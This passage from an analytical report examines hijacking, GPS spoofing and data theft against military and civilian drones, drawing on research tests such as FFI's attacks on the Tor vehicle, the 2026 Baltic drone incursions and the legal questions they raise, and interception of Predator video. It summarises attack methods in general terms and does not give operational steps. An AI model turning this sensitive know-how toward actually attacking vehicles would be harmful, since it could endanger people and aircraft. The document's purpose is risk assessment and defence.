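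Shepard and colleagues concluded that making a drone spin out of control and crash "is not difficult" with such equipment, but that controlling it precisely is hard. They also thought that a cheap commercial signal simulator could confuse a civilian drone's navigation, whereas building a transmitter like theirs would take a skilled researcher about a year. A wreck is therefore weak evidence of a sophisticated adversary. A gentle landing at a chosen airfield would be much stronger evidence, so it matters whether Iran's captured RQ-170 landed in one piece.

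Two years later, in a fuller analysis titled *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*, the Texas group (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) defined a drone as captured when the attacker can eventually specify its position and velocity estimates. This definition doesn't require control over the drone's movement, so a captured drone may still be hard to steer. In their field test, the group captured a helicopter drone but achieved only rudimentary control before navigation errors made it crash. They also distinguished overt attacks from covert ones, in which the attacker tries to get past the checks in both the receiver and the navigation software. Their analysis suggested that a covert attacker might take a drone far from its flight plan without raising an alarm.

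Steering has become more precise since then, at least against consumer drones. Noh and colleagues criticised the 2014 method because the drone's direction kept changing unpredictably and the underlying model left out failsafes. They examined how four popular consumer drones reacted when satellite navigation failed, and adapted their approach to each. In field experiments and simulations, they moved the drones in chosen directions with errors of less than 3 degrees in the best case and less than 20 degrees in the worst. Over a kilometre, an error of 3 degrees puts a drone about 50 metres off target, and an error of 20 degrees about 350 metres. The smaller error might be enough to reach a particular field, but with the larger one an attacker could more plausibly push a drone out of an area than deliver it to a chosen place.

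The outcome depended heavily on the drone's failsafe. Three of the four drones resumed satellite navigation once a signal returned, and could not tell whether it was genuine. The fourth, the 3DR Solo, switched to hovering without GPS and did not switch back automatically, so false signals no longer affected it. The manufacturers had designed the automatic recovery for places such as streets between tall buildings, where drones often lose the satellite signal briefly, and had not considered a deliberate attack.

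Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues (2022), in *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*, built a system that let a person alter the false GPS signals with a keyboard or joystick during an attack. They tested it on commercial drones from DJI and Autel in a closed chamber. The drones were still vulnerable ten years after White Sands, but complete control took careful adjustment in real time.

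All of these teams attacked civilian drones that used unencrypted signals, and the Korean team studied each model in advance. A military drone with an encrypted receiver and better inertial sensors would be a harder target. But an adversary who has captured the same model can study its failsafe to learn how the drone will react.

### An attacker already inside the vehicle

An intruder in one of the vehicle's own computers may be able to reach the brakes and engine as well as the navigation, without having to imitate a satellite. In 2022 Kaasen, Grov and colleagues at FFI, Norway's defence research establishment, tested this by attacking a real military vehicle called Tor, as they describe in *Towards data-driven autonomous cyber defence for military unmanned vehicles*. Tor is a tracked ground vehicle of the THeMIS type, made by the Estonian company Milrem. It has a diesel-electric engine,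 reaches 20 kilometres an hour and can drive by remote control or with autonomous software that FFI added.

The researchers assumed that an adversary had already compromised one component, perhaps through a supplier before the mission, and studied how that component could affect the others. Tor's components communicate by publishing messages on named topics, such as brakes or lights, and each message goes to every component subscribed to its topic. A compromised component can therefore publish a false message that the others treat as real. Because some attacks could break parts of the vehicle, the team tested the attacks in a simulator first, then ran a selection on Tor from a computer connected to its internal network.

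Flooding the network with meaningless data cut the connection between Tor and the operator's handheld controller. The video froze on its last frame and reports on the vehicle's condition stopped. Both resumed when the flood ended, although some experiments had unexpected side effects that required a restart. Flooding Tor with properly formed messages had no noticeable effect on control, and the team could not find out why.

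False messages aimed at particular parts had greater effects. One attack repeatedly shut down the generator, which restarted after a few seconds each time, until the researchers ended the attack to avoid damaging the generator. A false emergency stop halted Tor immediately, and someone had to send a specific command before it would drive again. False brake messages also stopped it, and the software that issued drive commands received no indication of the cause. Tor's built-in software ignored drive commands while the brakes were on, which kept the motors from straining against the brakes and damaging themselves, as the team had suspected they would. The same method could release the brakes, which the researchers warned could lead to uncontrolled movement.

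This stops a vehicle and cuts off its operator, but it does not let the attacker drive the vehicle away. The researchers list false drive commands as a possible attack but did not test them in the simulator or on Tor. A separate experiment on a small ground robot, the GVR-BOT, had a similar result. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *New Cyber Algorithm Shuts Down Malicious Robotic Attacks*, malicious traffic overwrote the robot's guidance data, and the robot stopped responding to legitimate commands.

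An important limitation of the Norwegian results is that Milrem's restrictions kept the researchers from turning on the protections in Tor's messaging software, which can authenticate components and encrypt their messages. Without these protections, any computer on the network could send messages. Kaasen and colleagues argue that most of their attacks would still work with them on, because a compromised component that the vehicle trusts would already hold the right keys. This is plausible, but they had not tested it. They also note that encryption adds a delay that may be too long for some of the vehicle's messages.

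To detect the attacks, the team then recorded about 317,000 malicious and 18,000 harmless data packets and trained a simple classifier on 70 percent of them. On the rest, it missed fewer than 1 percent of the malicious packets and wrongly flagged around 5 percent of the harmless ones. A second type of detector, trained only on harmless traffic, reached 99 percent accuracy.

These figures overstate how well the classifier would work on an ordinary mission. Almost 95 percent of the recorded packets were malicious, whereas nearly all packets on an ordinary mission would be harmless. At a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the classifier would flag 500 of every 10,000 harmless packets, and a crew would soon learn to ignore it. The researchers expected more realistic traffic to weaken their results considerably. Some of their attacks also sent messages much faster than the vehicle normally does, so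 an intruder who sent only a few at the right moment might be harder to detect.

The researchers thought that choosing the right response would be harder than detecting an attack. A vehicle out of contact with its crew might have to disable a sensor, ignore certain messages or abandon the mission, so a false alarm could cause the disruption an adversary wanted. Madsen, Grov and colleagues (2024) have since continued FFI's research on vehicles that defend themselves. The potential harm is also growing, because the same type of vehicle can carry weapons. A THeMIS with a remotely operated weapon station took part in a European demonstration in Norway in 2026, according to FFI's *The European Defence Agency tested unmanned combat vehicles in Norway*. Nobody tried to command a weapon in the 2022 tests, so they provide no evidence that an intruder could fire one.

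### Takeover as a counter-drone measure

Police and armed forces also take over drones, where the law allows it, to protect airports, bases and public events. Their equipment identifies the protocol, or message format, that a drone and its controller use, and then sends the drone new orders. If this works, the defenders can land the drone somewhere safe instead of leaving it in the air or dropping it on a crowd. This is technically very close to an enemy hijacking, except that the defenders have the authority to do it.

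Most public reports of such takeovers concern EnforceAir, a system from D-Fend Solutions, and many come from the company itself. In 2021 the drone news site sUAS News carried the company's announcement that EnforceAir had taken control of a drone and landed it during a police exercise in Oslo. INTERPOL cautioned in its report on the exercise that the results might not be a reliable guide to future performance.

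There is a little official evidence from 2025. A US Army photograph from the exercise Combined Resolve 25-02, which the trade site Unmanned Systems Technology reproduced, shows one of the Army's own Skydio X10D drones descending after EnforceAir 2 took it over. The photograph confirms one success but does not show how many attempts failed or how well the drone's link was protected that day. D-Fend Solutions' *UK Counter-Drone Demonstration* reports that all the drones it took over in Britain flew safely to the planned landing point, but this is a seller's account of its own product, and it does not count any drones the system failed to take over.

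In July the US Department of Transportation said that the counter-drone effort at the 2026 World Cup had led to the seizure of more than 700 unauthorised drones. The trade publication Unmanned Airspace reports that police in Atlanta and Mexico City were among the users of EnforceAir there, but the total covers the whole effort. Officers may have seized many of those drones by finding the pilot rather than by taking control of the drone.

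Takeover works best on drones whose protocols the defender already knows. The marketplace site Aviation Souk lists EnforceAir 2 as covering common commercial brands such as DJI, Autel and Parrot, with a growing library of protocols for modified and racing-style drones. A drone that uses an unfamiliar protocol may escape until the system's maker adds that protocol to the library. If the link is encrypted, even a defender who knows the protocol cannot send a valid command without the key, unless the designers made a mistake. Success against shop-bought drones is therefore poor evidence that an enemy could take over a well-protected military one.

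Some drones have no radio link to seize. Many drones in Ukraine now receive orders through a long fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them. In September 2026, *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reported that these made up 70 percent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. Other drones need no operator after launch. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and killed three people. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) reports that investigators found no antenna in the wreckage, only a small commercial computer running software that had picked out propane tanks as the target. According to *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026), experts considered the system experimental.

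Defenders could not have taken over that drone by radio, and its owner could not have called it back. But in October 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research organisation, reported that Russian forces were also using Shahed strike drones with cameras and radio control to pursue moving targets. An operator can redirect such a drone in flight, but defenders can attack the new radio link.

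### Orders to fire

The English-language public record contains no documented case of an adversary commanding another force's armed drone to fire. Writers usually cite other kinds of incidents. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) opens with the loss of the RQ-170, the virus at Creech Air Force Base and the 2012 crash of an S-100 surveillance drone in South Korea, none of which involved an adversary firing a weapon.

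The absence of a public case is only modestly reassuring, because armed forces often keep their losses quiet and an explosion could destroy the evidence. The technical obstacles give better reason to think that such an attack is hard. A false satellite signal can move a drone but cannot carry an order to release a weapon. To make the drone fire, an attacker would need to send orders that it accepted as genuine and get past any separate steps its designers require before firing.

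An intruder in the control station might avoid part of this problem by using the crew's own equipment. A red team in GAO's review gained this kind of access to a US weapon system, but that does not show that the team could have fired anything. An assessor should therefore treat a false order to fire as a possible result of a compromised control station, but one that has no confirmed example from a real conflict.

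### How severe is the loss of one vehicle?

The risk of physical injury depends on the vehicle's weight, its weapons and what is beneath or in front of it. A crash alone can kill people. The S-100 that crashed in South Korea hit its control vehicle, killing one person and injuring two. The South Korean military reportedly investigated whether GPS interference from North Korea had caused the crash. If it did, the interference killed someone even though North Korea may never have steered the drone.

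Any degree of lost control is likely to cause some mission loss. The loss is obvious when a drone crashes or turns for home, but a drone that is 100 metres out of place may go on filming the wrong building, and its owner may act on the pictures. How control is lost also affects how soon someone notices. The operator of a vehicle like Tor would see the video freeze within seconds, whereas a slow drift might go undetected until the vehicle failed to arrive.

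How long the harm lasts varies just as much. Tor's video came back as soon as the flood of data stopped, but the false emergency stop lasted until someone sent the right command, which could take a long time if the vehicle was out of contact. A crashed or captured vehicle may be lost permanently.

The compromise may also affect more than one machine. A false satellite signal can mislead other receivers within range, including those on friendly vehicles and civilian aircraft. A drone that returns can also be dangerous. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station*, describes a presentation by the security researcher Nick Aleks on using one infected drone to compromise its control station or other drones, which already trust it to some extent. An owner who recovers a drone after an unexplained absence should inspect it before connecting it to anything.

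The risk of escalation is low when an unarmed vehicle comes down on its owner's side of the front. It rises if the vehicle crosses a border, as diverted drones have done in the Baltic states, because the government on the other side has to decide how to interpret the flight before anyone has examined the wreck.

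## Weapons diverted onto the wrong people or country

An adversary can make a drone hurt someone without controlling its weapon. Long-range strike drones usually explode on impact, so sending one off course also changes where it explodes. It may hit people in a country that is not fighting.

In 2026, some of the drones that Ukraine sent to attack refineries and ports in northwestern Russia came down in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, three NATO members that border Russia and support Ukraine. Russia, Ukraine and the Baltic governments disagree about why the drones came down there.

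### The Baltic incursions of 2026

Stray drones hit all three Baltic states in March, and one struck the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power plant. The most damaging strike came on May 7, when two drones flew into Latvia from Russian airspace and hit an oil depot in Rēzekne, 40 kilometres from the border. Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, reports that the drones damaged four empty storage tanks and injured nobody. Firefighters had to put out about 30 square metres of smouldering ground.

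The political damage was greater. Latvian officials first said they had not shot the drones down because they could not guarantee the safety of civilians and infrastructure. Defence Minister Andris Sprūds then reversed this position and said the armed forces must shoot such drones down. Prime Minister Evika Siliņa said he had lost her trust and the public's, and he resigned on May 10.

On May 19 a Romanian F-16 on NATO patrol shot down a drone over Estonia. *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) describes this as the first time an allied jet had destroyed a drone believed to be Ukrainian. The next day, because of another drone, people in Vilnius, Lithuania's capital, went into shelters, the airport closed and parliament was evacuated. It was the city's first such alert since 2022.

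Lithuania responded by publishing details of the interference. It had counted 36 Russian spoofing transmitters, up from three at the start of 2025, with a reach of 450 kilometres. Livingstone reports that the transmitters are in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland, and that interference rises whenever Ukrainian drones fly towards Russian targets.

Overnight on November 11, at least four more drones entered Baltic airspace while Ukraine attacked the Russian port of Ust-Luga. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports that NATO sent up jets and that one of the warnings to take shelter covered Kaunas, a Lithuanian city of about 300,000 people. Nobody reported injuries. The jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone over Lithuania, according to Euronews' *‘A restless and difficult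 night’ in the Baltics* (2026).

The latest public count comes from Estonia's Defence Minister, Martin Herem, who said Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace 39 times on 12 separate days and that six had fallen on Estonian territory (Daily Baltic, *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times*, 2026). The most recent entry he listed was on November 27.

### What the governments say

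Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, admitted that the drones that hit Latvia were Ukrainian, but blamed "Russian electronic warfare deliberately diverting Ukrainian drones from their targets in Russia". Höller calls his statement the strongest public confirmation yet that Russia uses diversion as a tactic. However, Sybiha's explanation is an accusation by a country at war with Russia, and it spares Ukraine the blame for poor planning. It also leaves open whether Russia chose Latvia as the new destination or only wanted the drones to miss their targets.

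Lithuania says Russia is steering the drones into NATO airspace. Latvia's public response focused on its own air defences, and both countries asked NATO to strengthen air defences in the region. NATO has condemned the strikes but has not threatened retaliation.

Estonia is more cautious. Herem said possible causes included human or technical mistakes in setting routes and Russian air defences, which might have interfered with the drones electronically or hit them. He had no confirmed explanation for a drone that reached Estonia on November 11 after crossing Lithuania and Latvia.

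Russia says the Baltic states let the drones through on purpose. In July its deputy foreign minister, Mikhail Galuzin, told the Russian state outlet Sputnik that Russia had "verified data" that they had provided air corridors, but Sputnik published none of this data (*Baltic States Provide Airspace for Ukrainian Drones Attacking Russian Infrastructure*, 2026). On November 23 the foreign ministry made the same charge against Estonia and said it had documented the flights. Meduza's *Russia protests Estonia's planned land border closure* (2026) reports both the charge and the Baltic states' denial.

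Alexander Perendzhiev, a Russian commentator and reserve colonel who teaches at a Moscow university, offered another explanation. He suggested that Ukraine might be deliberately sending drones towards European countries so that those countries would blame Russia (Баталина, 2026, *Политолог объяснил причины появления украинских дронов над Европой*). This was his opinion about Ukraine's motive, and he had no flight data to support it.

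### Aimed at allied soil, or only lost?

Russia has an obvious reason to make the drones miss, since they are attacking its ports and refineries, and it could do so without caring where they went next. Steering them to a chosen place in Latvia would be much harder, as the White Sands researchers found with their own drone. A drone landing in Latvia is therefore good evidence that something went wrong with its navigation or route, but weak evidence that anyone aimed it there.

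| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Russia steers drones at targets in NATO countries | Recordings of a false signal that tracks one drone and leads it to a particular place, or intercepted orders to do so | The same false position appearing on every receiver in the area |
| Russia disrupts navigation to protect its own sites | Broad interference that begins as drones approach, followed by scattered crashes | Repeated hits on valuable targets far from any planned route |
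| Ukraine set a wrong route, or the drone broke down | A wrong destination in the drone's memory, or a failed part in the wreck | A correct route in memory and false positions on other receivers nearby |
| Russian fire damaged the drone | Holes or burns, and a sudden turn on radar during an interception | Undamaged controls and a smooth track |
| Ukraine planned to cross Baltic airspace, with or without permission | A stored route that crosses the country | A stored route that stays outside it |

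Very little of this evidence is public. Herem said the surviving parts of drones found in Estonia gave no reason to doubt Ukraine's statement that it had not planned routes through Estonian airspace. This slightly weakens the Russian charge, but an explosion can destroy the drone memory needed to settle the question.

The Estonian numbers are also evidence against a regular corridor for Ukrainian drones. Herem said Ukraine had used thousands of drones against targets near Estonia during the period, so even if the total was only 2,000, fewer than one in 50 entered Estonian airspace. Most stayed only a few minutes. If Estonia had opened a safe route, Ukraine would presumably have used it more. The same figures make it unlikely that Russia both can send drones into Estonia at will and wants to do so often, although a few deliberate diversions could have gone unnoticed among many accidental ones.

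Estonia may have missed some drones, however, so the figure of 39 is best treated as a minimum. Its radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently, and when people found drone wreckage near Aakre in August, the authorities did not know when the drone had arrived.

Lithuania's transmitter count shows that Russia has built up its ability to interfere. It does not show which drones it affected, and the stated reach of 450 kilometres can mislead. Satellite-navigation frequencies travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth limits how far a ground transmitter can reach. A standard approximation is:

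distance in kilometres ≈ 4.1 × (√antenna height + √receiver height), with heights in metres

With a transmitter 100 metres up, this gives about 450 kilometres for an airliner at 10,000 metres, but only about 80 for a drone at 100 metres. Lithuania's figure therefore probably describes the danger to high-flying aircraft. Rēzekne is more than 300 kilometres from the nearest part of Kaliningrad, so if the drones that hit the depot were flying low, a transmitter elsewhere in Russia is a more likely cause than one in Kaliningrad.

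Both drones hit the same oil tanks, which suggests that someone aimed them there but does not prove it. Two drones with the same destination and the same navigation error would end up in the same wrong place. Ukraine was also sending drones to attack oil facilities, so if these two carried software that recognised storage tanks, they might have homed in on the Latvian ones without anyone redirecting them. The public does not know whether that happened, and without the flight data, the target alone cannot show who chose it.

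Diversion alone is poor evidence of hostile intent, as an incident over Lithuania shows. On September 15, NATO jets shot down a drone there for the first time. President Gitanas Nausėda identified it as a Russian Gerbera meant for Ukraine and said preliminary information indicated that Ukrainian electronic warfare had thrown it off course. Meduza's *Ukrainian electronic warfare apparently knocked a Russian attack drone off course* (2026) reports that the drone carried an explosive device. Nausėda did not accuse Ukraine of attacking Lithuania. *Gitanas Nausėda* (2026), from the Lithuanian news agency BNS, quotes him as saying that the incident was most likely not a deliberate act against his country.

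Public evidence strongly supports the claim that Russia interferes with Ukrainian drones, and it is plausible that this interference caused many of the incursions. The claim that Russia selects targets on allied soil remains unproved. Russia may also know that its interference sends armed drones into neighbouring countries and accept that result without intending it. By the end of 2026 it almost certainly knew of the risk.

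### The warning of a staged attack

In August 2026 Lithuania's defence minister warned that Russia could use recovered parts of Ukrainian drones to stage an attack on Baltic infrastructure and undermine NATO support for Ukraine, according to Euronews' *Russia might use fake Ukrainian drones to target Baltic infrastructure, Lithuania warns* (2026).

In a diversion, Ukraine launches the drone and Russia interferes with it in flight. In a staged attack, Russia would launch the drone itself, using hardware Ukraine had lost, perhaps months earlier, and rely on the wreckage to implicate Ukraine. Better navigation on Ukraine's drones would not prevent this, because Russia would not need to spoof anything.

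The minister described something Russia might do, and there is no public confirmation that it has done so. Still, the warning means investigators should not treat Ukrainian parts in a wreck as proof that Ukraine launched the drone. Radar tracks, the launch site and the drone's stored route are better evidence of who launched it. Governments also need to avoid the opposite mistake, since an embarrassed ally could dismiss a genuine stray as a Russian fake.

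### Who answers in law

More than one state can be responsible for the same damage. The main rules are in the *Articles on State Responsibility* (2001), which the UN's International Law Commission drafted and courts often use as a guide. Ukraine sent armed aircraft that entered other countries' airspace without permission. Good intentions do not remove its responsibility, but it could plead force majeure. This defence applies when an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond a state's control makes it materially impossible to obey a rule. The Commission's commentary gives the example of bad weather that diverts a state aircraft into another country.

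A counterfeit signal resembles a storm in some ways, but a state cannot plead force majeure if it assumed the risk. In March Ukraine could say that it had not expected its drones to reach Estonia, but by November this was much harder to argue. The Articles on State Responsibility leave open whether a state with a valid excuse must still pay for material loss, so Latvia might have a claim for its tanks even if Ukraine had broken no rule.

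Foreseeable interference also affects the duty to take precautions. *Additional Protocol I* (1977) to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both Ukraine and Russia, requires anyone planning an attack to take constant care to spare civilians and to take all feasible precautions. A planner who expects spoofing could choose a route farther from the border, use navigation that does not depend on satellites, or program the warhead not to explode if the drone detects that it is lost. States generally understand "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. Ukraine could reasonably object that a longer route takes its drones over more Russian defences, but it would have more trouble defending a decision to change nothing after repeated incidents.

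Russia's position depends more on what it intended. The law of war permits a state to deceive the weapons coming at it, whichever side started the war. But if Russia took over a drone's navigation to hit a Latvian depot, Latvia could argue that Russia had used force against it with somebody else's weapon. The law is less clear if Russia only foresaw the crash. The Protocol requires defenders to protect civilians under their own control, which does not obviously include people across a border. Latvia could rely instead on the International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel* judgment (1949), which held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights.

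Lawyers disagree about whether unintended damage can ever count as an armed attack, which would allow the victim to use force in self-defence. In its *Oil Platforms* judgment (2003), the International Court of Justice gave weight to the lack of proof that Iran had aimed a missile and mines specifically at American ships. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought the scale and effects of an operation matter and the intention does not, even when the effects spill over into a third country. A minority disagreed. Damage to four empty tanks is probably too small to qualify on either view, but the disagreement would matter if a diverted drone killed many people.

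Russia's charge against the Baltic states also raises the question of whether they broke international law. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes letting another state use one's territory for aggression against a third. That would apply only if Ukraine's strikes were aggression, and Ukraine says it is defending itself against an invasion. Neutrality law offers Russia a better argument, because the old rules forbid neutral countries to let warring states move munitions across their land. Hathaway and Shapiro (2017), in *The Internationalists*, argue that the ban on aggressive war freed other states to help its victims. But Heintschel von Heinegg (2007) argues that the law of neutrality still matters for states that favour one side. Even if he is right, Russia would have to prove that Estonia gave permission.

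### Deciding within minutes

A country with an armed drone overhead cannot wait for this evidence. At 180 kilometres an hour, a drone would fly from the Latvian border to the Rēzekne depot in about 13 minutes. Nausėda said that Lithuania has "very little time to prepare" because Vilnius is so close to the border, and that he wanted to detect drones while they were still over neighbouring countries.

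A drone's heading also does not reliably indicate its destination. On September 1, Estonia detected around a dozen drones near its border, one of them flying towards the city of Narva. Estonia activated its air defences and Turkish fighters took off. The drone then turned back towards Russia without crossing the border (Myronyshena, 2026, *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*). About half an hour later, another drone entered the southeast of the country. The jets did not fire, and neither drone crashed in Estonia.

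Identifying a drone takes longer than its flight. On the day of the September shootdown, Lithuania's defence minister spoke only of an "object" that had come from Belarus, according to Lrytas' *Kaunas provided more information on the downed drone* (2026). The president named the type the following day. The first news reports on November 11 described the drones as unidentified, as in Reuters' *Baltic nations briefly issue drone alerts as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (2026).

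It helps to decide whether to shoot down a drone separately from whom to blame for it. A government can destroy a dangerous drone over its own territory without knowing who sent it or why, as long as the falling debris would not be more dangerous. Retaliation requires knowing both, so it should wait until investigators have examined the wreck, the radar tracks and the signal recordings. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, and early press reports blamed Russia. Poland and NATO then concluded that it was probably a Ukrainian air defence missile, so a Polish strike on Russia that evening would likely have been retaliation for a Ukrainian accident.

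A country can also be accused of involvement in a drone attack without public evidence. On November 21, 2026, Russian Telegram channels claimed that Ukrainian drones had attacked Kaliningrad, and later claims suggested that the drones might have come from Lithuania. Daily Baltic's *Expert says Kaliningrad drone reports grew beyond evidence* (2026) cites a military expert who said no reliable source had verified the attack. Lithuania's crisis centre said it had detected no objects in Lithuanian airspace. Low-flying drones can escape radar, so this did not disprove the accusation, but no public evidence supported it.

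Russia has already backed its version of events with threats. In its protest to Estonia on November 23, it warned that such actions "come close to triggering open war with Russia". A week later, Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Grushko said Russia would take Estonia's "hostile actions" into account in its military planning, according to Коммерсантъ's *МИД РФ пообещал учесть «враждебные действия» Эстонии в военном планировании* (2026). In Daily Baltic's *Kuusk says Russia is playing victim with threats against Estonia* (2026), Kaimo Kuusk, a former Estonian ambassador to Ukraine, says he thinks Moscow blames its neighbours because it cannot admit that its air defences are failing. Whatever its motive, Russia can divert a drone into Estonia and then cite the flight as evidence against Estonia.

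### How severe is a diversion?

Diverted drones could severely injure people, although the Baltic countries have been lucky so far. When Höller wrote in May, no stray Ukrainian drone had reportedly hurt anyone there. The tanks at Rēzekne were empty, and a fire would have been much worse if they had been full. Later that month, a Russian drone hit an apartment block in Galați, Romania, and wounded two people. No public proof shows that anyone had diverted that drone, but the strike shows the harm a single drone can do when it hits a home.

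Each diverted Ukrainian drone fails to hit the Russian refinery or port it was aimed at. The Baltic counts probably understate the number of drones affected, because they leave out those that lose their way and crash inside Russia.

An alert may last only a few hours, but the transmitters remain, and Latvia's defence minister was still out of office after the fire was put out. Detection can take minutes, when radar picks up the drone at the border, or an unknown number of days, as with the wreck near Aakre. Ukraine may not learn that a drone has strayed until another government calls.

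A diversion can also help the adversary with later attacks, because each incursion reveals how quickly a country detects drones and whether it can shoot them down. Estonia can destroy them, but Herem said that keeping the necessary defences ready around the clock in peacetime would take more than 1,000 people.

Escalation is the most serious risk and the hardest to estimate. After the Galați strike, Romania's foreign minister said it could justify emergency talks under Article 4 of NATO's treaty, but no member has invoked Article 5, which treats an attack on one ally as an attack on all. Members have shown this restraint while the damage has been small. If a drone killed a hundred people in Vilnius, they would come under pressure to invoke Article 5 before investigators could establish who had sent the drone there.

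## Theft of video, plans and technical secrets

Data theft can go unnoticed because the drone keeps flying, its operators still receive video and nobody has an obvious reason to investigate. An owner usually learns eventually if a drone has crashed or flown to the wrong country. The harm from stolen information comes when the adversary uses it, so an assessor needs to know how long it will stay useful and what the adversary could do with it in that time.

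### How long stolen data stays useful

| What the adversary copies | Typical useful life | How it can cause harm | What ends its usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live video | Minutes | Fighters leave before a raid or ambush the troops they see on the screen | The people in the picture move |
| Routes and operator locations | Hours to days | Air defences wait along the route, or artillery hits the crew | The crew moves or the planners choose another route |
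| Keys and passwords | Until someone changes them | The adversary reads later video or enters the control station | A new key or password |
| Designs, target libraries and AI models | Years | The adversary builds copies, prepares countermeasures or looks for flaws | The owner redesigns or retires the system |

A target library is the set of images or radio signatures that a weapon's software compares with what its sensors pick up. An AI model here is a trained program that recognises objects or chooses routes. An adversary with a stolen copy of either can test camouflage in private until the software fails to recognise the camouflaged object.

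These times are approximate. The design of a cheap drone at the front may be out of date within months, while the manual for an aircraft that will serve for decades stays useful. Video also stays useful for longer if the adversary records it. A few weeks of recordings can show which roads and houses the owner keeps watching, and so what the owner is planning.

The adversary also needs time to use what it takes:

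useful time left = useful life − time to collect, decode and deliver

If a picture of a patrol stays useful for 20 minutes and takes 15 to reach a nearby fighter, the fighter has 5 minutes to act on it. If the picture takes two hours to arrive, the patrol will have gone. A stolen blueprint is almost as useful two months later, so weak encryption that delays an intruder for a day may be enough for live video but not for a blueprint. An adversary can also store encrypted files and wait for someone to find a weakness in the cipher.

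Some stolen data is valuable mainly because it helps an attacker prepare a different attack. Shrestha and colleagues point out that drone databases often hold flight paths, no-fly zones and telemetry, the stream of reports on the drone's condition. They also describe how an adversary who obtains a drone's official firmware could study and alter it, then gain complete control, but only by getting the drone to install the altered version.

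### Predator video on militants' laptops

The best-documented theft of drone video came to light on December 17, 2009, when The Wall Street Journal published *Insurgents hack U.S. drones* (Gorman, Dreazen and Cole, 2009). It reported that Iranian-backed fighters in Iraq had regularly captured live video from American Predator drones with software costing as little as $25.95. According to CBS News' *U.S. was Warned of Predator Drone Hacking*, the Air Force learned of this in late 2008, when copies of the video turned up on a Shiite militant's laptop, and more turned up on other laptops in July 2009. *Pentagon plays down security breach with US drones* (De Luce, 2009) instead dates the first find to July 2009 and quotes an unnamed source describing "days and days and hours and hours of proof". HeraldNet's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy videos, Pentagon says* reports that the military also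 found evidence of at least one interception in Afghanistan.

The fighters received the drones' video without breaking into any system. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Predator drone download by Iraqi insurgents wasn't 'hacking'*, the drones sent the video unencrypted, so anyone with suitable equipment could receive it, like a television broadcast. US officials said they had no evidence that the fighters had controlled the drones or interfered with their flights.

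Gorman and colleagues wrote that the intercepted video could show militants which roads and buildings were under surveillance and remove the element of surprise from some missions. However, the reports from 2009 do not link the interceptions to any particular failed raid or soldier's death.

Passive reception leaves no trace on the owner's network, and the United States discovered the interceptions only because it captured the laptops. The date of discovery is therefore poor evidence of when the interceptions began, which may have been before the 2003 invasion. CBS News cites a 2005 report for the CIA director in which Saddam Hussein's minister of industry recalled seeing live overhead video, supposedly of American bases in Turkey, Kuwait and Qatar. According to the report, the source was probably unencrypted video from US drones, which a young relative of Saddam's had found and downloaded.

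American officials had known of the flaw since the campaign in Bosnia in the 1990s. In 1996 a senior Pentagon official, Paul Kaminski, said that sending Predator video through commercial satellites would make it available to anybody in the receiving beam. He was describing the benefit of wider distribution, but an enemy in the beam could receive the video too. The Predator's links were unencrypted by design, according to a 1999 presentation at an Air Force school. In 2002 a British engineer who scanned satellite signals as a hobby found a NATO video feed by accident.

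Members of the Joint Chiefs of Staff discussed the problem in 2004 and 2005. According to De Luce, they worried mainly that Russia or China might intercept the video, alter it and feed it to American commanders. Senior members of the Joint Staff dismissed the concern, and officials assumed that insurgents could not exploit the flaw.

That assumption later proved wrong. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the software was freely available in Baghdad, where people used it to watch European football without paying.

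### Why the video had no encryption

*Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos* (2009), a blog post by a security researcher at Columbia University, suggests three causes: the age of the design, the difficulty of managing keys, and cost.

When the Predator entered service in the mid-1990s, equipment that could encrypt video quickly enough was uncommon and might have added a lot of weight and expense. Few enemies of the United States seemed able to intercept the signal. By the time interception became easy, the military owned many ground stations built for unencrypted video, and to encrypt the signal it would have had to upgrade or replace them along with the drones.

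Keys were a separate problem because many units on the ground need to watch the same video, and each needs the key to decode it. If they all share one key, an enemy who captures a single receiver can watch everything until the owner changes the key. A more elaborate scheme limits that damage but is harder for soldiers to use, and a unit that loads the wrong key loses its video, possibly in the middle of a fight. The post compares the lives that might be lost to key problems with those that might be lost to interception. In 1995 that comparison could reasonably have favoured unencrypted video, but the choice was much harder to defend ten years later, after the CIA director had received a report that Iraq had probably watched the feeds.

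CBS News adds that the Air Force had hoped to replace the Predator with DarkStar, a stealthier drone from a class meant to be capable of encryption. The Pentagon cancelled DarkStar in 1999, which left the Predator in service with the old link. In December 2009 an unnamed defence official told reporters that the problem had "been addressed", but the Journal reported that work had begun only that year. Long War Journal (2009) relayed a report that the flaw affected video from all US military aircraft, not only drones.

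### Doubts about the $26 program

The cheap software that made the story famous may not have been the tool used. Graham (2009), head of the security company Errata Security, argued that the program, SkyGrabber, could not show live drone video. It collected files, such as music and films, that other people were downloading over satellite internet, and he said the drones used a different technology.

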